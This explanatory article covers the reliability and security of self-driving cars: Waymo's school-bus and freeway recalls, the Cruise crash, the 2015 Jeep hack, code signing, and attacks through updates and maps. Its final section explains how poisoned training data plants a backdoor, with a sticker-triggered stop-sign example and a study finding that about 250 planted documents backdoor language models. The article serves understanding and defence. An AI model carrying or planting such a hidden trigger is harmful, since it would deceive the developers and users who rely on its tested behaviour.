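# Security and reliability of AI in self-driving vehicles

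## What changes when software does the driving?

In a self-driving vehicle, hardware and software do the driver's work of watching the road, steering, braking and estimating what other people are about to do. The longest-running large programme began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 under the name Waymo. Both dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

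An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving, with no human supervising. Engineers write only part of its behaviour by hand. Much of the rest comes from training on recorded data, and the established methods for making car software safe and secure were not designed for software trained this way.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Each level describes whether the human or the system must watch the road, and which of them must act when the automation cannot continue. People often misread the levels as grades of driving skill.

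A car with a lane-centring system such as General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise holds its lane and its distance from the car ahead, and on some roads the driver may let go of the wheel. This is Level 2, or driver assistance. The human remains the driver and must watch the whole time, because the system can disengage at any moment. According to IIHS, the weakness of this arrangement is that supervising is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much.

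Level 3 cars are very rare. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022. Its Drive Pilot feature at first worked only in dense motorway traffic below 60 km/h. Within those limits, the driver could watch a film. When the conditions were no longer met, the car alerted the driver, who had about ten seconds to take over. If the driver didn't respond, the car braked to a halt with its hazard lights on.

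A robotaxi is Level 4. The driver's seat is empty, and the passenger in the back may be asleep or have no licence, so the ADS can't rely on a person to take over. It has to bring the car by itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the car can stay without creating much danger. This usually means stopping, preferably at the side of the road, because a car stopped in a live lane is still a hazard. Level 5, driving without human input under all conditions, does not exist.

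A more capable driving system can have a lower automation level. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer a privately owned car across a whole city, which Drive Pilot never could, but it is Level 2 because the owner must watch. Tesla's taxi service in Austin moved up the scale when it began operating without a person watching from inside the car. It opened in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car and began public rides without one in January 2026, according to the Chinese business report *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026).

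Every level below 5 has an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places in which the system is designed to drive. This domain can shrink as well as grow. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its cars remained driverless on surface streets, and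 Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

People can still help with a trip when the driver's seat is empty. Suppose a removal lorry blocks a narrow street and a worker is waving. The vehicle can stop, send its camera views to an operations centre and request guidance on whether the lane is closed and whether it may cross the centre line. A person there replies or suggests a path, while the ADS continues to steer and brake. This is called remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a distant person works the controls directly. Zhou Guang, who heads the Chinese developer DeepRoute.ai, told 刘 that operators must distinguish problems that need a response within seconds from those that can wait for minutes. Even a response within seconds is far too slow to prevent a collision, so the car must be able to avoid one on its own.

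### How many there are

Waymo runs the largest driverless ride service in the United States. It was reported in November to provide more than half a million rides a week, up from about 400,000 in February (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It operates in 15 American cities and plans to open in London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). California is the best place to check such claims because it publishes ride counts. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 51,000 a day, and nearly half of the miles carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and the news outlet Semafor reported that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (cited in Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

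Tesla's numbers are harder to interpret. In early June it had 42 robotaxis on the Texas register and about 20 running without supervision. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (IT之家, 2026) reports that by mid-November the register held 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, but notes that a registered car may not yet carry passengers. By 26 November the register included 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built two-seater, of which riders had logged only 518, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Miles driven are a better measure of the public's exposure to a system, and *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) calculates that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles per week as Tesla in late October.

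*Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) notes that Amazon's subsidiary Zoox is also expanding. In China, the main operators include Pony.ai and Baidu, whose Apollo Go service reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. That figure is a year old, and the service was growing quickly.

### One second at 30 miles an hour

A robotaxi is travelling along a city street at 30 miles an hour, or about 13 metres a second. A parked delivery van blocks the way of a cyclist riding near the kerb. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) divides the software's work in responding to such a situation into six modules.

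The driving software first processes raw data from its sensors. Cameras record colour and shape. Radar measures distance, and it measures speed from the change in frequency of its echo. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return. Light that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. A typical lidar sweeps the scene ten times a second.

Next, the car must work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, enough to place a car on the pavement instead of in its lane, so many systems also match sensor readings against a detailed stored map. Waymo relies on lidar and detailed maps, while Tesla uses cameras and much less detailed maps, which makes each car cheaper but more dependent on its cameras.

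The perception module turns points and pixels into objects, each with a type, a place, a speed and a degree of confidence. For example, it might detect a cyclist 25 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres a second. The prediction module uses this information to work out several possible futures and give each a probability, such as an 80% chance that the cyclist swings out around a van and a 20% chance that she stops behind it.

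The planning module then compares paths. In a simple version, it assigns a penalty to every outcome and picks the path with the lowest expected penalty, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its penalty. Suppose driving on at full speed has a penalty of 1,000 if the cyclist swings out and zero if she stops, while slowing down has a penalty of 3 in either case, for the delay. If the chance of her swinging out is 80%, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, so the planner slows down. It would still slow down if the chance were 1%, but below 0.3% it would drive on. So if the perception module mistakes the cyclist for a bicycle leaning on the van, and the prediction module therefore puts the chance of movement at 0.1%, the planner will calculate correctly and still send the car through at full speed.

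Finally, the control module converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure, measures how the car responds, and corrects. The whole loop typically repeats about ten times a second.

Self-driving software has to produce correct results on time. At 30 miles an hour a car needs about 15 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road, and each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.3 metres. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of deadline. A task can miss a soft deadline without harm, its result is useless after a firm deadline, and missing a hard deadline can be catastrophic. Software called middleware carries data between the modules and schedules the tasks so that the urgent ones run first.

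### One network from camera to path

In this design, the perception and prediction modules are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The design is still modular because engineers can read what each part passes to the next. If the car brushes past the cyclist, they can check whether the system missed her, misjudged her or planned badly. However, information is lost between the parts. Once the system has reduced the cyclist to a labelled box with a speed, it no longer has her glance over the shoulder, which a human driver would have used.

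An end-to-end model removes the hand-offs by using one network to turn sensor data into a path, or even a steering command. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia showed an early version in 2016 that turned images from a single front camera into a steering angle. (Curran and colleagues use "end-to-end" differently, for the entire chain from sensor to wheel, whatever its design.) The basic training method is imitation. For each moment in a large collection of human driving, the training program compares the network's path with the human driver's, and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between them.

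An average score can hide failures in rare situations. If ten clips in ten million show a freeway closed for roadworks, getting all ten wrong barely changes the score. Small errors can also accumulate. A car that drifts slightly off the human driver's path reaches positions that appear nowhere in the data, so the network has no example to imitate. Developers respond by using simulation, giving rare cases extra weight, and making the network output readable objects alongside the path. Most systems called end-to-end are therefore not purely end-to-end.

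A newer approach uses vision-language models, which are trained on text and images together and so have some general knowledge of things that driving data rarely contains, such as a hand-lettered detour sign. In 2024 Waymo researchers presented EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that takes camera images and writes out a planned path as text, and can include its reasons. Waymo acknowledged that EMMA handled only a few frames at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computing. In December 2025 Waymo described a compromise for its own cars, in which a fast network fuses the sensor data and a slower vision-language model contributes in unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.

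Zhou Guang told 刘 that automated driving cannot rely for long on prior information and rules, and will need better models. He sells such models, but the industry is moving in the direction he describes. This shift makes the result harder to vouch for, because each hand-off it removes between parts of the system was also a place to put a check. A developer can add a separate checker that rejects any path through a solid object, but the checker needs its own way to detect those objects.

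### What ordinary car software could take for granted

A conventional car also runs on a great deal of software. Dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, each control a function such as the engine, the airbags or the brakes, and exchange short messages over an internal network. The anti-lock braking unit, for example, reads the speed of each wheel. If one wheel slows much faster than the car, it is about to lock, and the unit briefly releases the brake on that wheel. An engineer can write this as a requirement, a programmer can implement it, and a tester can check the program against that requirement. If the unit fails, a warning lamp comes on, the ordinary brakes still work, and the driver takes more care. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, a hazard's rating depends partly on the driver's ability to keep control.

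Nobody can write a complete specification for driving. To turn "do not hit pedestrians" into code, a programmer would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, including one who is in a wheelchair, in a costume or half hidden by a van door. Developers instead train the software on examples. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, describes the result as implicit rules grounded in statistics over large collections of data. A tester can measure how often these rules give the right answer on a test set, but has no complete specification to check them against. A car can therefore behave dangerously even when every part works as built, which engineers call a functional insufficiency.

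The inputs differ just as much. A 16-bit wheel-speed reading has 65,536 possible values, and a test rig can try all of them in a morning. The number of possible high-definition colour images has about 15 million digits. Almost all of those images are noise, and most of the rest differ in ways that should not matter, but no one has proved that a trained network treats two images alike whenever a human would. Anyone with a printer or paint can also add to what the cameras record without touching the car.

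An ADS changes often, whereas brake software might stay the same for the life of a car. This is partly because, as Curran and colleagues observe, companies respond to each new crash scenario they find by collecting data on it and retraining. Retraining adjusts shared numbers throughout a network, so a fix for construction cones can alter how the car treats cyclists. Dede and colleagues conclude that developers must assess security and robustness throughout a system's life, since a single assessment applies only to the version tested.

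The largest change is that there is no driver. In an ordinary car, a person catches many small faults that nobody records, such as cruise control braking for a shadow or navigation suggesting a turn into a canal. In a robotaxi, the automated driving system (ADS) has to detect faults itself, including errors in its own perception.

### Reliability, safety and security

People use the terms "reliability", "safety" and "security" loosely, but the differences matter for understanding what can go wrong with an automated driving system (ADS). Reliability is the probability that a system does what its designers specified, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unreasonable risk of harm to people. Security is the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to misuse the system, disable it or extract information from it.

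Reliability, safety and security can each fail alone. If a robotaxi's lidar dies and the car pulls into an empty parking bay, the passenger has to call another one, but nobody is in danger, so only reliability has failed. The three cars that drove into the closure on Highway 101 are the most likely example of a safety failure alone. Paoletto mentions no broken part or intruder in describing the DMV's reasons, and nobody was hurt, but driving into a work zone puts road crews at risk. Security alone would fail if a thief copied camera recordings from an operator's servers and used them to follow one person's movements around a city, while every car in the fleet kept driving correctly. Curran and colleagues consider such surveillance a serious risk because the cars carry so many sensors and companies can combine the recordings of many vehicles.

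Improving one of the three can weaken another. Ranjbar and colleagues give the example of encrypting the messages on a car's internal network. Encryption makes the messages harder to forge, but it takes processor time, and on a small control unit that can make a safety-critical message miss its deadline.

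## Why do self-driving cars fail when nobody attacks them?

An ADS can fail because a part breaks, because a programmer made a mistake, or because its design does not cover what is happening on the road. Car makers have decades of practice dealing with broken parts and programming mistakes. Gaps in the design are harder to find and fix, and they cause most of the failures that robotaxi operators have had to report as defects.

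A lidar motor can seize and a computer can overheat. Engineers measure how often these parts fail, fit backups, and program the car to stop if a part fails. Suppose a braking computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup fails just as often but for unrelated reasons. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion.

A programming error is code that does something its author did not intend. If one module outputs distances in feet and the next interprets them as metres, a pedestrian 30 feet away appears to be 30 metres away, more than three times the real distance. The error occurs whenever that code runs, so an engineer can reproduce it, trace it to a line, correct it and add a test to detect it if it comes back.

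ISO 21448, the international standard on the subject, gives two sources of functional insufficiency, in which nothing is broken or miscoded. The specification may be incomplete, for example because nobody decided what the car should do at a flooded junction. Or a component may not perform well enough, as when a network recognises most pedestrians but misses some who are crouching. The standard calls whatever exposes the insufficiency, such as the flood or the crouching pedestrian, a triggering condition.

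Backups do little against this kind of failure, because a second copy of the same network will misread the same picture in the same way. Testing helps only with triggering conditions somebody has thought of.

A large fleet also meets rare scenes often. Take one that occurs once in ten million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait a thousand years for it on average. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so they would have met it every five weeks. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US road safety regulator.)

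### What the recalls were for

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its product must report it to NHTSA and remedy it. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is only a software update. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a tally of NHTSA's records, lists six from 2024 to mid-2026. All six concerned how the cars drove, not worn or broken parts. The tally leaves out some hardware trouble, since an operator can replace a dead sensor in its own depot without reporting it.

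Some of these failures began with a wrong prediction. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart because their software misjudged where it would go as a tow truck pulled it backwards and at an angle. Other failures began when the software misjudged an object. In May 2024, a Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in an alley after its software gave the pole a low "damage score", so the planner put little weight on avoiding it. *Software may cause vehicle to hit roadway barrier* (2025) describes a recall of 1,212 Waymo vehicles because those running software from before November 2024 could also hit chains and gates.

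A car can also perceive a danger correctly and respond badly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the event.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. A simple traffic rule requires drivers, usually in both directions, to stop and wait until the signals are off.

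On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped at first. Then, according to NHTSA, it turned briefly right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus, and drove away along its far side. Children were getting off as it passed. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October.

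Waymo gave its explanation two months later in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The rule about making way for buses was sensible, but a change to another part of the software led cars to apply it in the wrong context.

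Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district's bus cameras were still recording violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, since the rollout took until 17 November.

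That explanation cannot account for the later violations. The district reported another on 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes two more on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first happened after a remote assistance worker wrongly told a waiting car that the bus's signals were not active. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported.

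On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. The total is not public because NHTSA's filing marks it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). It probably includes many incidents beyond Austin's list, since 19 of the 23 violations Austin had counted by late January were already in the November letter. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

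### Why the behaviour was hard to repair

A learned behaviour is harder to repair and check than a faulty brake hose, partly because one visible failure can have several causes. Waymo's recall report describes cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. The safety engineer Phil Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed. If he is right, those cars may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, in which case changing when a car yields would not help. The district and Waymo collected data together on the buses' light patterns in December, which suggests that the company also suspected a recognition problem. Changing the car's own judgement of when to yield would also not have corrected the wrong answer that the remote worker gave on 12 January.

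A self-driving car must detect a school bus's stop arm before it can follow a rule never to move while the arm is out. The rule may take only one line of code, but detection depends on a trained network, which may have only a side view of the bus, at dusk, with a tree in the way. Engineers can set the car to stop when the network's estimated probability of an active stop signal is 10% instead of 50%. The car will then miss fewer real signals, but it will also stop more often for buses that are merely parked, with traffic behind it. Retraining the network instead risks disrupting other behaviour.

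Koopman speculates that the deeper cause was a move by Waymo to end-to-end learning, which he expects to do better in ordinary driving but to be harder to fix in rare cases. In its filing, Waymo mentions only a change in how the software predicts other road users, so his explanation remains a guess. He also points out that, whatever the cause, Waymo drove most of its first 100 million miles with earlier software, so those miles could not reveal a behaviour introduced in August 2025.

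Waymo could also have protected the children while its engineers worked by shrinking the operating domain. The Austin district asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, about eight hours of each school day. Waymo declined, according to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes. After the flood in April 2026, however, the company restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It filed the recall while it was still developing a permanent remedy. Such restrictions reduce the number of rides, but they can work before anyone understands the fault.

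### How would anyone know that a repair had worked?

NHTSA's "majority" shows that the problem continued after the fix, but not that the fix had no effect, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period since then includes most of a school year. If the cars had committed three violations a week for nine weeks, 27 in all, and then one a week for 35 school weeks, most of the violations would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds.

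Waymo's own figure of no citations since March has a different weakness. A car is cited only if a person or camera sees the violation, and there are few school buses to pass during the summer holidays. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depended on people seeing a violation happen. A month without citations therefore proves very little in a city without cameras.

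The useful measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested the data needed to calculate it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025 that requires Waymo to state, among other things, how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA also asked how the company monitors whether its cars obey the signals on buses.

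If the chance of a violation at each encounter with a school bus is p, the chance of getting through n encounters without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation would be good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, and 30,000 that it is below one in 10,000. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, Education Week reported, so the company could collect this evidence within weeks or months. The encounters would have to include difficult ones, such as approaching a bus from a side street, and somebody would have to check the video for violations instead of waiting for tickets. Strictly, the count would have to restart after any software release that affects how the cars behave around school buses.

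Counting how often vehicles encounter school buses would also settle a dispute over whether Waymo's cars perform better around them than human drivers do. Waymo's safety chief said they do, but the company did not give the rate behind this claim. Koopman estimates that the cars' performance was perhaps ten times worse, and a blog post in School Transportation News puts the figure at 65 times. Both estimates divide violations by the number of vehicles in Austin, though Koopman uses 200 for the number of Waymos and the blog post uses just over 100. Dividing by the number of vehicles is unfair to robotaxis, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and passes far more buses than a private car does.

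The Austin case shows that people respond to tickets. About 98% of the drivers ticketed for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford, a district police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison with human drivers is fair in one respect, since cars that share the same software are in effect one driver, and a violation by a second car is therefore a repeat offence.

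### Cones on the freeway

In another recall, as in the school bus one, the problem returned after a remedy. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how its cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, and on 19 April there were five such events. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

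Waymo names two causes, which could act separately or together. A car might not recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard and enter the zone because that seems safer. Better cone recognition would not fix the second error, because the car would still misjudge which hazard matters more.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, rank them correctly against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Slowing the car is the most robust of the three measures because it helps even when the network's classification is uncertain. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to assist a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June, and every affected car had the update by 29 June.

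California's freeway ban followed in November, after three cars entered the closure on Highway 101. It is not yet public whether the June software failed in the same way as before or met a new triggering condition.

### The Cruise crash

In the school bus incidents, a car moved when it should have stayed where it was, but nobody was hurt. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made the same basic mistake after hitting a woman in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her first as she crossed against the light, throwing her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but struck her and ran over her before it stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

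No part of the car had broken before the crash, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its vehicles to seek a minimal risk condition by pulling out of traffic, because a car that stays in a live lane after a light sideswipe may cause another crash. That manoeuvre was wrong for the collision that had actually occurred. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to reconstruct the crash, found that the woman's lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

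The minimal risk condition depends on what has just happened, though people often treat it as a fixed and safe fallback. After a collision, the car has to work out immediately which option carries the least risk, when its earlier picture of the scene may be wrong. A human driver who had just felt that impact would have got out to look. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, then pulling over is better than stopping in the lane only when the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 10,000.

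Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed the software so that a car would stay still after this kind of collision. Cruise estimated that the old software could have led to a collision with a similar risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company can drive for years without an event that rare, then have it happen repeatedly once its fleet is large.

Cruise also kept regulators from seeing what had gone wrong. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's staff played a video of the crash at the meetings. The DMV said that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise said that it had played the full recording. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet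 connections had probably interfered with the video in some of the meetings, but that Cruise's staff had still not told officials about the dragging. To anyone who didn't know about the dragging, the crash looked like one that a human driver had caused and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided.

The company's first written crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging as well. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports. It also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

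## How could an attacker get into a self-driving car's computers?

The Waymo and Cruise cars failed by accident, but an attacker could defeat any protection that depends on parts being unlikely to fail at the same time. A backup braking computer guards well against accidental failures, but if it runs the same software as the main one, an intruder who can switch off one can switch off the other a moment later.

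### The Jeep hack of 2015

Researchers first showed on ordinary cars what an intruder could do. In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending false messages on its internal network. Critics replied that anyone who could get inside the car could just as well cut a cable. A year later the same groups broke in remotely, through Bluetooth and other routes. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) recounts this history and describes the attack that made the subject widely known.

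Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller picked a 2014 Jeep Cherokee partly for its large attack surface, the points where an attacker can feed something into a system or reach its controls. The touchscreen radio had its own mobile phone connection, and someone had accidentally left a communications port open on it. Miller could use that port to run his own code on the radio from his living room. He could then change the music and the air conditioning and read the car's position, but he could not yet control the brakes.

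A second chip in the radio connected the radio to the car's internal network. The chip installed new software without checking who had written it, so the researchers replaced its software with a version that passed on any message they chose. Most cars use a controller area network (CAN), on which every control unit receives every message and nothing in a standard message proves who sent it. The Jeep's steering unit accepted commands from this network because the car could park itself. Valasek and Miller used that feature to turn the wheel and also disabled the brakes.

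Both effects worked only at low speed, because they relied on functions intended for mechanics, which the Jeep accepted only when it was moving slowly. The researchers needed those functions to get past the Jeep's checks. When its brake unit received contradictory instructions about emergency braking, it turned the feature off, whereas a Toyota Prius they had tested earlier followed whichever message came more often. Cutting the engine's power worked at high speed too, and slowed a Jeep on a highway from 70 mph to a crawl. In 2016 they also turned the steering at high speed, but with a laptop plugged into the car.

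The researchers first told Fiat Chrysler about a flaw in October 2014. The company released an update on 16 July 2015, *Wired* magazine published the story five days later, and a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles followed within the week. Sprint also closed the open port on its mobile network. FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told regulators that this was the more important step. It protected every car at once, whereas the update protected only the cars that had installed it.

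The missing check on new software stands out as the most useful lesson in Miller's *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019). Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have carried on as far as the steering if the chip had verified the code. In 2016, a Chinese team, Keen Security Lab, exploited a similar gap in a Tesla Model S, and Tesla then added the check.

In code signing, the manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. The car holds a matching public key, which can verify the signature but cannot create one. If an attacker alters even one byte, the fingerprint no longer matches and the car rejects the software.

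Miller also complained that the Jeep never detected the attacks or reported a problem to Chrysler, even though he and Valasek had attacked it hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times.

### A computer that is supposed to steer

Valasek and Miller had to make their commands to the Jeep look like they came from a parking feature. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) describes how a self-driving car's automated driving system constantly sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. A manufacturer can't restrict those commands to parking speed, because the car needs them on the freeway. Anyone who takes over the driving computer can therefore control the steering, throttle and brakes at any speed, without the extra work that Valasek and Miller had to do.

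The Jeep's driver could grab the steering wheel when it turned, but passengers in a car without one also lose that way of resisting an attack. In such a car, "you're completely reliant on the car to drive itself", Miller told Dark Reading in 2018 (*Miller & Valasek*), when he and Valasek were both working on security at Cruise.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested several kinds of interference, including false lane lines projected on the road, in 13-second runs on small research vehicles that followed a road by camera. They assumed that the attacker was already inside the system. Altering the network's output before it reached the wheels caused a large, steady steering error, while the computer's workload and frame rate stayed about the same. Flooding or delaying the system slowed processing but changed the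 steering little. A monitor that checks only for an overloaded computer would therefore miss the more dangerous attack. The vehicles moved at 1 to 2 metres a second and had no special defences, so the experiment doesn't show how easily anyone could do this to a robotaxi.

The main barrier to an attacker is separation between the car's outside connections and its driving systems. Miller and Valasek advised that the module that handles outside communication should have no direct connection to the CAN network and should not be the same computer as the one that drives. They also recommended isolating passenger tablets and removing unneeded features, including Bluetooth. A robotaxi can't be completely isolated because it has to receive trip requests, maps and software, but engineers can install a gateway that lets through a short list of message types and blocks everything else. The gateway then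 becomes a target, as it was in the Jeep, so its own software needs to be signed.

Robotaxis also let strangers sit alone near the sockets under the dashboard, and one car may carry twenty unknown people in a day. A private owner usually knows who has been near those sockets. But robotaxis return to a depot, where staff can inspect them and install updates, and the company that owns them can shut down a suspicious car remotely. That is an advantage over the Jeep, though an intruder who gained access to the shutdown command could use it to strand cars in traffic.

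### Updates and maps

A fleet operator sends new software to its cars over the air. An attacker who could do the same would have the most control possible, because the malicious code would be driving the car. The defenses are code signing and a check at start-up that the installed software is still the signed version. The car should also refuse to go back to an older signed release whose flaws are public.

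A signature shows who approved the software, but it doesn't guarantee that the software is good. Waymo's August 2025 release, after which its cars drove past school buses, presumably had a valid signature. Malicious code that an intruder inserted before the signing would have one too. In a case outside the car industry that came to light in 2020, intruders planted code in a product of the American company SolarWinds, which signed the product and sent it to thousands of customers. The defences are mostly organisational. A company can keep the signing key on a separate device, require two people to approve a release, and have an independent machine rebuild the software to check that the result is the same.

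False map data would give an attacker less control over a car. A missing stop line or a shifted lane on the map might lead the car into danger, but its sensors may contradict the map, and a well-designed car will rely on its sensors. An attacker could more easily use the map to close roads. Waymo's flood restrictions worked partly through map changes, and anyone who could make such changes could keep the cars away from a hospital. Operators can sign maps as they sign software, and can program cars to reject map changes that their sensors don't support.

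### Training data and the people who supply it

Much of an ADS is learned from data, so an attacker who can tamper with that data may never need to touch a car. Suppose a supplier labels ten million images of road scenes, and someone there adds 2,000 pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, each labelled as a speed-limit sign. The network gets its lowest average error by learning both the ordinary signs and the exception. It then has a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until an image contains the trigger, in this case the sticker. Researchers at New York University built a classifier with this kind of backdoor in 2017. It identified ordinary signs well but classified a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

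Ordinary testing is nearly useless against a backdoor, because a test set without stickers gives a normal score. Reading the network doesn't help much either. Dede and colleagues describe deep networks as black boxes whose lack of theoretical guarantees is one reason for their vulnerability. (Adversarial inputs, a separate danger, exploit weaknesses that nobody planted.)

In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that data poisoning may be easier than people had believed. About 250 planted documents were enough to give language models of very different sizes a simple backdoor. That number doesn't carry over to cameras and lidar, but the finding matters to developers who build a driving model on top of a general vision-language model, as Waymo's researchers did with EMMA, because the general model was trained on data that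 someone else collected.

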